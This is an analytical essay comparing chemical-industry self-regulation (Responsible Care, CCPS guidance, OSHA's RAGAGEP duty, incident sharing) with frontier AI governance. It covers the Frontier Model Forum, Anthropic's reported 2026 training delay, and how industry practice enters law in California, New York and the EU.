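A shared reputation gives every company a reason to want the others to be careful, but it also gives some companies a reason to let the others pay. Suppose careful conduct costs a company $10 million a year and adds $50 million to the value of the industry's reputation, which benefits companies in proportion to their sales. A company with 30% of the sales gets $15 million back, so it should pay even if nobody else does. A company with 2% gets back only $1 million, so it does better as a free rider, benefiting from what the others spend.

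The membership of Responsible Care fits this reasoning fairly well. King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to belong if they were large, concentrated on chemicals, or had well-known names, which they measured by asking business students whether they recognised the companies. But companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were also more likely to belong. These companies had the most to learn from the programme and the most to gain from looking like everyone else, and King and Lenox describe membership as a possible "smoke screen" for them.

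Non-members also free rode on Responsible Care. Barnett and King found that accidents at member companies did less damage to the industry's share prices once the programme existed, but that members' own shares were no better protected than those of companies that had paid nothing towards it.

The recovery in share prices does not show that plants became safer. The programme's first code dealt with community outreach. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. Barnett and King think this openness explains much of the improvement, since people who already know a plant's dangers learn less from an accident there. Openness also helps neighbours prepare for an emergency, but companies could have provided it without repairing any faulty equipment.

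### Members' pollution

King and Lenox tested conduct directly by following 3,606 chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. American plants must report their toxic releases to the government every year, so the researchers had a record that did not depend on the trade association. They weighted each chemical by the smallest spill that the law treats as an emergency, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured whether each plant was getting better or worse against that benchmark.

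Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics. This stricter test had little data because it relies on companies that joined or left the program, and few did. Membership in the sample rose only from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed that improvement.

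The programme would have looked like a success without non-members for comparison. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Moffet and colleagues report that Canadian members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999, though government reporting rules and legal phase-outs of some chemicals contributed. King and Lenox found that American non-members cut emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at their old pace. The programme may have led campaigners to focus on companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

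A later study by the economists Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined pollution and accidents using plant records from 1988 to 2001. Its pollution results, which von Knebel quotes, are even worse for the programme than King and Lenox's. Taking part raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants whose owners did not take part. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the gap equals between three and four years of ordinary progress. The economists tried to correct for the tendency of dirtier companies to join, in part by using trade association membership from before Responsible Care existed, when a company could not have joined for the programme's sake.

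### Members' accidents

Pollution is only a rough guide to process safety, because a plant can emit very little in a normal year and still explode. The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, therefore studied accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) and reached a much more favourable result. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, across 2,963 plants over 14 years.

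In the raw figures, members' plants had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year, against 1.12 at other plants. But companies with more dangerous plants may have been keener to join, so a fair comparison needs an estimate of how many accidents members would have had outside the programme.

The economists used a feature of environmental law to isolate Responsible Care's effect on accidents. The government was forcing companies to cut certain hazardous air pollutants whether or not they joined the programme. Companies that emitted mostly these pollutants could keep the programme's promise to reduce pollution at little extra cost, so they were more likely to join. If the mix of pollutants has no effect of its own on accidents, the extra membership it produces is close to random. The economists argue that this condition holds, because burning off a toxic vapour before it leaves the chimney does nothing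 to stop pressure building up in a tank. They also controlled for plant size, past government inspections and other influences on safety.

Their estimates for members' plants were as follows:

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | Without Responsible Care | With it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Process safety accidents, and those involving breaches of rules related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
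| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 (not significant) |

The first row shows a fall of 69% and the second a fall of 86%. The second row is more relevant to CCPS, which works on process safety, but its figures are inconsistent with those in the first. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, so they cannot be more frequent, yet the estimate without the programme is 6.70 in the second row and 4.31 in the first. The two rows come from separate models, which can contradict each other in this way when the margins of error are wide. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

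The economists also compared members' plants with similar plants outside the programme and estimated a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, or roughly 30%. This matching can only account for differences that appear in the data, so the estimate may still be biased. Some reduction in accidents looks more likely than not, but the 69% figure is not very reliable.

Members could well have had fewer accidents while polluting more. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference by the costs and benefits of each improvement. Fewer accidents meant lower liability and insurance costs. Much of the improvement could come from senior managers paying attention, and workers had good reason to cooperate because accidents could hurt them. Cutting pollution often meant buying new equipment or redesigning the process, and the law did not regulate several of the chemicals, so a company might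 get nothing back.

The companies' shared reputation probably also gave chief executives who wanted to protect their share price more reason to question a colleague about a fire than about solvent emissions. An explosion is on the news that evening, while a year of slow releases is only recorded in a government database. The losses that Barnett and King measured followed accidents.

### Adding outside auditors

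Responsible Care's leaders accepted that self-rating convinced no one. From 2005, the American association required every member to be certified by an outside auditor, and a company that missed the deadline could lose its membership. According to von Knebel, companies with 26 to 40 sites had to have at least six of them checked, and those with more than 40 sites at least eight. Members chose their own auditors, which must have made the auditors less willing to be harsh.

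The change let researchers compare the programme before and after it acquired outside checks. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on members' emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, ran a similar test for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect.

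Serious accidents are so rare that a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. Andrew King, whose work with Lenox had embarrassed the industry, is more positive about the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credits the association with changing the programme's leadership and setting up a system to discipline and help companies that fell short. He also cites later research in which members were more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. That is encouraging, but it does not show that certification itself cut emissions. Vidovic and colleagues looked for that effect and did not find it.

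CCPS has neither the self-ratings nor the audits, so any peer pressure among its members has to come from informal contact on committees, which is presumably weaker. But a polluter has less reason to join CCPS to deflect criticism, because few members of the public have heard of it.

### Von Knebel's lessons for AI

Von Knebel suggests that AI standards could start out fairly weak. Companies stay away if the first standards are too strict, whereas Responsible Care let them "go at their own pace" and became stricter after they had joined. Von Knebel also thinks that weak early standards would do less harm to the credibility of an AI programme, because public opinion matters less in AI, but warns that they could create a false sense of security.

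The chemical industry's record only partly supports the claim that gradual growth made Responsible Care effective, which comes largely from the programme's supporters. Companies joined and the rules became stricter, but certification became compulsory only about 15 years after the American launch, and researchers then struggled to detect any effect. On the same timetable, an AI programme would begin compulsory audits long after the models it was written for had become obsolete.

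Von Knebel recognises the need for speed. One person involved in Responsible Care admitted that the American association had let it "go stale" in the late 1990s and suggested a review every five to seven years. By 2000, government rules covered about 75% of what the programme asked for, up from 13% in its early years, so members could no longer claim to be doing much more than the law required. Even a five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. A review at the end of 2021 would have come before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the next would not be due until the end of 2026.

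Von Knebel also recommends concentrating on a few leading AI developers instead of seeking support across the industry. Responsible Care needed wide membership, and the American association's members now account for 85% to 90% of the country's chemical production by volume. Power in AI is more concentrated, so an agreement among a handful of developers could cover much of the field. If that changes, von Knebel would include more developers. Much of Responsible Care's benefit seems to have come through changes in company culture, so von Knebel wants an especially responsible developer to lead and pass on its habits.

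Developers may also have selfish reasons to take part. Some insurers gave chemical companies discounts of up to 30% on environmental liability cover, depending on how fully they had implemented Responsible Care. For AI, von Knebel singles out legal liability as a possible incentive and also mentions recruitment. A developer that loses researchers because they think it is reckless bears the loss itself, whatever its competitors do. This makes recruitment a more dependable incentive than the industry's reputation, which also benefits companies that do nothing to improve it.

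### Six rivals and everyone else

With six members, the FMF should be less prone to free riding, because each company bears a large share of any damage to the industry's reputation and so has more reason to contribute than a small chemical company did. But King and Lenox mention a small group of companies as only one of the advantages that the American nuclear industry had when it organised its peer inspections. Government regulation also reduced competition between nuclear operators, and a regulator was ready to punish them. AI developers, by contrast, compete fiercely and face weak enforcement.

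Competition also means that a rival's accident can help a developer as well as hurt it. If one developer's model helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack, customers might lose confidence in AI altogether, which would hurt every developer, or they might switch to a competitor's model. Well-known brands do not always prevent a general loss of confidence. Barnett and King cite research on car recalls which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall. Tougher laws after an accident would probably apply to all the large developers too. Developers therefore share an interest in avoiding disaster, but the prospect of winning a rival's customers weakens it, a problem Dow did not have to worry about six kilometres from its plants.

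The chemical results also suggest that peer pressure works best where safety measures cost little and failures are conspicuous. Some AI failures would be conspicuous. A biological attack planned with a model's help would be at least as conspicuous as an explosion, if investigators could trace it to the model. But preventing AI failures looks more like controlling pollution than preventing chemical accidents, because it can mean delaying a product, refusing paying customers or moving scarce researchers to other work. Attention from senior managers is not enough to achieve all of that. If a developer saves money by testing less, its competitors may not find out for years.

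The Frontier Model Forum's conditions for joining, which include a safety review process, could exert some of the same influence as peer pressure, but only before a company becomes a member. Responsible Care asked members for a new self-rating every year. The Forum describes no equivalent, nor any procedure for dealing with a member whose safety work gets worse after it joins. Its directors are also mostly heads of policy. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's account, chief executives in Responsible Care put pressure on one another. A chief executive can order a plant to change, whereas a head of policy who is embarrassed at a meeting has to persuade someone else at the company to act.

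Peer pressure within the FMF does not reach developers outside it, such as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which make open-weight models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. Chemical companies outside Responsible Care mattered less because they made a small part of the industry's output, and because a plant can usually poison only the people near it, while a single open-weight model can spread worldwide. If the model turns out to be dangerous, its developer cannot take back the copies or close the accounts of people who misuse them, so even a developer that gave in to pressure could do less about the danger.

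FMF members have some commercial influence over outsiders. Under two of Responsible Care's codes, companies were to check the environmental performance of their suppliers and customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large cloud computing services, and could in principle set similar conditions on safety for developers who rent their computers. But they would be setting terms for their own competitors, which would raise antitrust concerns. A developer with its own data centres, or a supplier outside the group, could ignore the conditions.

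### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026 one member, Anthropic, tried to lead by example. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend.

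When Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model, it also moved more than 100 technical employees onto safety work from teams that make its models more capable, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company also promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones. Anthropic accepted the delay only 11 days after listing its shares, when new shareholders were watching.

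This is close to what von Knebel had in mind, in that a prominent developer makes a sacrifice, explains why, and invites the others to copy it. It is unclear whether they will. Gangwar raised the question in the first line of his article but did not answer it. By early December no rival was known to have announced a matching delay, but less than a week had passed, and a company might need longer to rearrange a training schedule. Competitors also had a clear reason not to follow, since they could use Anthropic's six-week delay to catch up or pull ahead.

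Amodei does not seem to be relying on example alone. In the same essay, he calls for laws that would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match. He also rejects stopping development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, a concern that peer pressure among American companies does not address.

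Rivals would also find it hard to check one another's delays. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required every sizeable plant to report its emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI developers have no comparable public record of training runs, failed safeguards or staff assigned to safety. If another company announced a six-week delay in January, outsiders would mostly have to rely on the company's own account.

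## How voluntary guidance enters law

Inspectors and courts could hold a chemical company to guidance that the industry had written for itself, even if the company ignored its peers. A regulator can copy such guidance into a rule, recommend it in an appendix, or order companies to follow good practice and leave engineers to work out what that is. A court can use the guidance to decide whether a company was careless. American chemical regulators have relied on these methods since 1992, and California, New York and the European Union have since adopted comparable clauses for AI.

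### The 1992 process safety standard

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, issued its process safety management standard in February 1992, after Congress had ordered it to and specified much of the content. Several of the standard's requirements resemble parts of CCPS's 1989 book, such as those on controlling changes to a process, keeping equipment sound and investigating incidents. The resemblance doesn't prove that OSHA took them from CCPS, because the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, had published a similar scheme in 1990 and many large companies were already working this way.

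Appendix D of the standard has a more definite link to CCPS, because its list of further reading includes CCPS's books on evaluating hazards and on managing process safety. OSHA labels the appendix non-mandatory, so a company can legally ignore the books. But the standard's binding part requires a team to analyse the hazards of each covered process by one of several named methods or an equivalent, and a team that has never done this needs instructions from somewhere.

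Regulators can give a document more force by incorporating it by reference, which makes it part of the rule as if they had printed it there. US federal agencies have to specify an edition when they do this. If a new edition comes out the following year, the old one remains the law until the agency amends its rule. This prevents a private committee from changing companies' legal duties on its own, but the law can fall years behind current engineering practice.

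OSHA's standard avoids much of this problem by using a more open phrase. An employer must document that its equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP) and must follow such practices when inspecting and testing it. Because the phrase names no author or edition, its practical meaning can change without a new rule. EPA's accident prevention rule imposes the same duty.

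The relief valve dispute shows why a RAGAGEP duty is useful. OSHA could not have known in 1992 how often maintenance crews left isolation valves closed. Once engineers generally accept the newer knowledge, an inspector can draw on it without OSHA amending the rule.

### How an inspector uses RAGAGEP

An inspector who doubts that a relief valve is adequate can ask which engineering practice the company followed in choosing it. The company names a published code or an internal standard. The inspector then compares the equipment with that document and asks for the calculations. If the pipe leading to the valve is narrower than the code allows, and the company has no analysis showing that the pipe is safe anyway, OSHA can cite the company for violating the 1992 standard. The people who wrote the code play no part in the case.

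In October 2009 OSHA applied this duty to BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion had killed 15 workers four years earlier. The agency alleged 439 new wilful violations, many of them failures to follow industry-accepted controls on pressure relief systems. BP contested the citations and settled most of them in 2012.

Equipment codes are better suited to enforcement than most CCPS books, because inspectors need requirements specific enough to determine whether a company has met them. Engineering documents usually use "shall" for minimum requirements and "should" for recommendations. In June 2015, OSHA sent its inspectors a memorandum on how to treat the two words. Industry groups challenged the memorandum in court, and OSHA replaced it in May 2016.

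Once an inspector can use a document to support a citation, the companies helping to write it have a reason to prefer "should" to "shall". A company's engineer on the committee may want "shall" because the safeguard matters, but its lawyer may object because an inspector will read the document. CCPS refuses to call its books standards, which probably makes members more willing to put frank advice in them, but it also gives inspectors less support for citations.

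The words "generally accepted" also limit what OSHA can demand. If a better safeguard exists but few companies have installed it, a company can argue that it is not yet generally accepted. The duty therefore works well for bringing careless companies up to their competitors' standard, but it is much less useful when the whole industry overlooks a hazard, as the industry codes did before the gas explosion at Kleen Energy.

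### Industry custom in court

American courts have long been willing to require more care than an industry customarily takes. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast ran into a gale, and two of the barges sank. Working radios would have given the tugs storm warnings in time to take shelter, but most tug owners did not supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still found the tugs unseaworthy. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care, but held that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology.

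Voluntary guidance is stronger evidence against a company that ignored it than for one that followed it. A company would have difficulty explaining why it ignored a well-known CCPS method, but one that followed the method could still lose if a judge or jury decided that the whole industry should have done more.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer. If the developer skipped a test that the FMF had recommended, an injured person's lawyer could ask why the company's industry body thought the test worthwhile. Passing the test would help the developer's defence but wouldn't settle the case. However, a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, and the injured person must show that the missing precaution would have made a difference. That is easier to show with a broken radio than with a language model whose behaviour even its developer may not be able to explain.

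### The US chemical rules in 2026

OSHA's standard has changed little since 1992. In December 2013, after a fertiliser explosion in West, Texas, killed 15 people, the agency asked for ideas on updating the standard, but it has not replaced it.

EPA tightened its accidental release prevention rule in January 2017, undid most of the changes in 2019 and tightened it again in 2024. The preamble to EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2019) includes CCPS in its list of abbreviations, but a preamble explains a rule and is not binding. The 2024 version required plants to look for gaps between the codes they were built to and the current editions, which strengthened the link to industry guidance.

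EPA now wants to loosen the rule once more. Its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on 24 February, would revise several parts of the 2024 version, including the provisions under which companies consider safer technologies. The Office of Management and Budget's agenda of planned federal rules lists the aims as avoiding duplication, removing unnecessary burdens and realigning EPA's requirements with OSHA's. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the proposal covers 14 substantive issues. In August the firm expected a final rule later in the year, but none was known by early December. Until one appears, the 2024 rule remains law, although many of its new duties don't apply until 2027.

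The basic RAGAGEP duty survived each of the earlier reversals. Guidance from a body like CCPS can therefore give engineers some continuity when governments keep changing the rules around it.

Companies can also use a voluntary programme to argue against regulation. The American Chemistry Council urged Congress to overturn EPA's 2024 rule in a letter to a House committee, *ACC House EC Comments Regarding RMP Hearing*. To show its members' commitment to safety, the council pointed out that its bylaws require them to take part in Responsible Care. It also argued that the rule would expose sensitive information about plants. This is a real concern, since a list of dangerous chemicals that could help neighbours could also help an attacker.

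### From the Security Code to federal law

Responsible Care also supplied the design for a federal programme. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American association added a Security Code to protect plants against theft, sabotage and terrorism. Companies scored each site on how hard it would be to attack, how bad the consequences would be and how attractive it was as a target, and used the scores to sort their sites into four tiers. They then assessed each site's vulnerabilities, starting with the riskiest sites, and chose protective measures to match.

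The government later set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). As von Knebel describes, CFATS took over the industry's practice of matching security measures to risk, its vulnerability assessments and their name, and much of its sequence of steps. Under the Security Code, firefighters, police, insurers or officials could verify a company's work, but CFATS relied mainly on its own federal inspectors. Its list of chemicals, and the quantities that brought a site under the programme, came mostly from EPA.

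This was probably a good division of labour. Companies had tried the method on real sites, so the government did not have to invent one, and federal inspectors then checked the results. Von Knebel also suspects that some of the Security Code's recommendations compromised safety for efficiency compared with the federal requirements. But the arrangement depended on Congress, which let the legal authority for CFATS lapse in July 2023.

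The government recognised the Security Code as an anti-terrorism technology, a status that protects its members from some liability after an attack. Von Knebel lists this protection among the incentives to adopt the Code. A developer that followed approved AI guidance might seek similar protection, which would be a strong incentive to join. But the protection would also reduce the pressure that courts can put on a lagging industry, so lawmakers would need to be confident that the guidance was good before granting it.

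### Fewer planned inspections for members

Belonging to a voluntary programme may affect how regulators treat a company even when no law gives members special treatment. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) examined OSHA inspections of plants inside and outside Responsible Care, including the overall chance of an inspection, the share that were planned, and how intensive the planned ones were.

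The economists mainly measured planned inspections. OSHA also inspects after accidents or complaints, so a company that has more accidents will see more inspectors. Planned inspections are the only type not triggered by a plant's performance at the time, which makes them a better sign of how the agency views a company. An earlier version of the study, *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2016), explains that the economists also corrected for the possibility that inspections had prompted some companies to join.

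Responsible Care participants had fewer planned inspections than non-participants, and possibly more lenient ones. But planned visits are only one kind of inspection, and participants' overall chance of being inspected was no lower. The final study still describes the result as significantly less regulatory attention.

Inspecting Responsible Care members less often would be a sensible use of a small staff if members really were safer, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's accident study gives some support to the view that they were. But the study's estimates were imprecise, and companies in the programme rated their own progress for most of its first 15 years. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program explicitly exempts workplaces from routine inspections if they maintain comprehensive safety programmes and low injury rates. Responsible Care members seem to have received some of the same benefit without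 having to meet those conditions.

A new AI regulator with few specialists would be similarly tempted to assume that the six FMF members need less attention than an unknown developer. But their models are among the most capable in the world, so an undetected failure at one of them could do much more damage.

### Best practices in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a frontier AI framework, a written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. The framework must describe how the company approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

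The clause in California's law requires a developer only to describe its approach to using good practice, whereas OSHA's standard requires a company to show that its equipment complies with good practice. A developer that gives an industry recommendation little weight could satisfy the clause by explaining how it considered the recommendation. But the law also requires developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so each developer in effect chooses which recommendations become enforceable against it by writing them into its framework.

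The Act does not define industry consensus or name a body that can declare one. The FMF is an obvious candidate, since its members include most of the leading American developers and its 2025 brief on biological thresholds presents an emerging industry consensus, which is almost the Act's wording. A developer that disliked the brief could argue that an "emerging" consensus is not yet a consensus. xAI, which develops frontier models but isn't an FMF member, could also argue that no one consulted it.

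New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also refers to industry practice. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to review their safety protocols every year in light of changes in their models and in "industry best practices". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

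Both laws may also depend on federal action. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, which would take a court ruling or an Act of Congress. If either removed California's clause, FMF guidance would lose one of its few routes into American law, though courts could still consider it as evidence of reasonable care.

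### "State of the art" in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most advanced capabilities could cause. Its wording is broad, and European standards bodies would normally supply the detail. The European think tank interface explains that writing standards can take years, while the duties for these models were to apply from August 2025. The EU therefore had a code of practice drawn up in eleven months to fill the gap.

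Signing the code is voluntary. It gives a developer a way to show that it complies with the Act, although the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta, an FMF member, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so it has to show compliance by other means. The Commission's powers to request information, examine models and order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

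The code defines "best practice" as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of these models as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risks. It defines the "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which "goes beyond best practice". Signatories must meet at least the state of the art in several central tasks, including testing their models and working out how harm might occur.

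Suppose the six FMF members agree to test their models for dangerous biological knowledge by asking questions as an ordinary user would. A university group then publishes a method that reveals abilities those questions miss. A developer in California could describe the members' test as industry-consensus best practice and do nothing more. In the EU, the members' test would still be best practice, but the university's method might already be the state of the art, in which case signatories would have to use it or something at least as good. RAGAGEP in its usual sense would also favour the members' test until the new method was widely used.

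In other respects the EU code works much as RAGAGEP does. A signatory that relies on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method must record why it chose it, just as a chemical company must document which engineering practice its equipment follows. The code also lists specific security measures but lets a developer replace one with another that achieves the same objective, provided the developer justifies the change. Some parts are more definite. For example, the code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations.

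### Has anyone cited the FMF?

Neither the code's safety chapter nor California's Act names the FMF. The chapter does name one voluntary document, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND on securing AI model weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model.) Developers have to report how far their security matches international standards or other relevant guidance, and the code gives RAND's report as an example.

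RAND's influence on the code seems to go further than that one mention. Under the code, developers must consider an attack by roughly ten experienced professionals who work for several months with a budget of up to €1 million and have major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. One of the attacker categories in RAND's report is almost identical, with the budget in dollars. The drafters evidently found the category useful because it was specific enough to test a defence against. The FMF's guidance has fewer passages this specific for drafters to borrow.

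The FMF could influence compliance even if the code does not mention it. The code encourages developers to share methods for evaluating models. It also requires them to estimate when they will reach each new level of risk, and they may draw on forecasts produced with other developers. An industry body is well suited to organizing both the sharing of methods and the joint forecasting.

Researchers close to the code also know the FMF's work. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter, was later the lead author of *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compares companies' frameworks with international standards. The paper cites the FMF when describing the frameworks' purpose and common features. This is not an official endorsement, but experts who work in both research and rule-making can bring ideas from one to the other.

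The comparison covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which are all FMF members or owned by one. Ziosi and colleagues found that their frameworks increasingly share a broad structure but often differ in terminology, processes and implementation. For example, Anthropic makes a Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for managing the risks, while OpenAI uses a Safety Advisory Group. Many frameworks don't define risk or explain why their thresholds are set where they are. If California asked these companies for their consensus today, they would probably agree on the outline of a safety policy but much less on what to do when a model reaches a given threshold.

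International standards have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these standards developed over decades in fields such as medical devices, so they define risk carefully and require a company to justify its criteria. But they are often abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind. The researchers recommend combining the two, which would suit the California clause, since it mentions standards and industry practice together but leaves each developer to decide how to combine them.

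### Who decides what good practice is

The EU has set the state of the art as its standard, which is higher than industry acceptance. Neither the Act nor the code specifies how to identify the state of the art or settle competing claims about it, as Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners. If the developers decided these questions among themselves, the distinction between best practice and the state of the art would disappear.

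The memo proposes letting a wider group of experts decide, including academics and civil society. Anyone could propose a method, and the EU's AI Office would assess it with help from a panel of independent scientists. The memo suggests three criteria. A method must be available, so that developers can feasibly adopt it, proportionate, balancing its effectiveness against the burden, and verifiable by people outside the company that uses it. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a summary by one of the partner organisations, also proposes a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to details that could help attackers.

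An FMF brief describing what its members already do would easily meet the first criterion. It would probably not meet the third unless the members released test results that others could check. The isolation valve figures would have met that criterion more easily, because an auditor could inspect the valves. If the AI Office adopted these criteria, FMF members would have a practical reason to publish evidence as well as recommendations.

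Using industry guidance in law still makes sense when regulators know less than the companies. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad legal principles with detailed rules for frontier AI. Detailed rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles and adding rules as knowledge improves, because developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at designing them.

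Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's. They therefore want regulators and third parties to closely monitor how developers apply the principles, and governments to urgently build their own expertise. The RAGAGEP system had similar oversight from the start. Industry wrote the codes, but OSHA inspectors could check equipment against them and issue citations. California has adopted the reference to industry practice without giving a regulator an equally direct way to judge whether the practice is good enough.

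Capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, also remains possible in the EU. Officials need to know what a safeguard costs and how much it slows a model down to decide whether it is proportionate, and developers hold most of that information. Chemical companies had the same advantage when they argued against expensive shutdown systems. The AI Office will need staff or outside experts who can run the safeguard themselves and measure both.

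## Sharing accidents and near misses

Judging a safeguard requires knowing how it has failed before, and companies hold most of that information. CCPS shares some of it through two channels. The Process Safety Beacon is a free monthly page about a real accident. The Process Safety Incident Database holds members' reports, including near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not), and is closed to outsiders. The FMF also has a closed channel, but no public equivalent of the Beacon.

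### The Beacon

In 2021 three contract workers at a plant in La Porte, Texas, were removing the actuator, the device that turns a valve, from a plug valve. They also removed parts that held the valve together under pressure. Acetic acid sprayed out and killed two of them. The Chemical Safety Board investigated and published a report naming the plant's owner, LyondellBasell.

A Beacon published in April 2025, "Knowing 'why' makes tasks safer", described the accident. The extract in *Process Safety Beacon*, an archive kept by JOIFF, an association for industrial emergency services, gives the year, the town and the workers' task but not the company. Anyone can find the name in the Board's report, but leaving it out probably helps readers think about their own valves instead of LyondellBasell's failings.

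CCPS's *April 2009 Beacon Information* (2009) describes the Process Safety Beacon as a one-page flyer with an eye-catching title, a picture and a short account of what happened. A committee writes and checks each issue. The intended readers include operators and maintenance workers, who are unlikely to buy a €100 book on initiating events. A supervisor can go through one page with a crew before a shift. The first issue, in November 2001, explained how traces of flammable material can create an explosive vapour inside a vessel. The Beacon now appears in more than 40 languages, and anyone can download old issues from AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon Archives* and copy them for non-commercial use.

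The estimate of one million readers is rough. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon Happy 20th Anniversary Beacon* gives that figure alongside 30,000 email subscribers, while its *The Beacon Just Turned 20* (2021) gives 40,000 subscribers. To reach one million people, each emailed copy would need 25 to 33 readers, which is plausible if supervisors pin it up or hand it round. CCPS was still using the same estimate in 2025, so it is evidently not a running count. No known study has tested whether plants that use the Beacon have fewer accidents.

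### The incident database

Accidents like the one at La Porte become public whether or not the company cooperates. But if a crew at another plant starts loosening the same parts and a supervisor stops them before anything escapes, no reporter or inspector will hear about it unless the company tells someone.

If the company belongs to the incident database, it can fill in a report. CCPS's *Process Safety Incident Database (PSID)* lists 13 required fields. The engineer writes descriptions of the event, the lessons and the follow-up actions, and picks most of the rest, such as the chemicals, equipment and range of financial loss, from menus. The report must give the country, but the state and the date are optional.

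The company's own administrator must approve the report before a database manager at CCPS checks that it makes sense and sends back any questions. *CCPS Process Safety Incident Database (PSID)*, an early paper by Vaughan and Kelly, engineers at Exxon and Syncrude, describes a design in which nobody can change an entry after CCPS accepts it. CCPS also destroys every paper and electronic record of the company's identity, the address and the date. Destroying these records protects the company well, but an engineer who later reads the entry cannot ask the plant's staff what else they found.

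Engineers at other participating companies learn from it. In *Lessons Learned from Process Incident Databases*, Sepeda recommends searching the database before a team analyses a process's hazards, because the search may turn up dangers that nobody on the team has encountered. Sepeda was the contact for companies that wanted to join, so he had reason to promote the database, but the advice is sensible. He also suggests using database entries as material for safety alerts such as the Beacon. Workers at companies outside CCPS could then learn about the near miss with the valve without anyone finding out where it happened.

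AIChE's *Participation in PSID* limits participation to CCPS members that are neither government bodies nor regulators, so regulators do not get access. CCPS's participation agreement bars companies from disclosing the data to third parties and requires someone at every meeting to act as an antitrust monitor, much as on CCPS's book projects. The agreement states that without strict confidentiality the project "could not attract Participants and could not exist".

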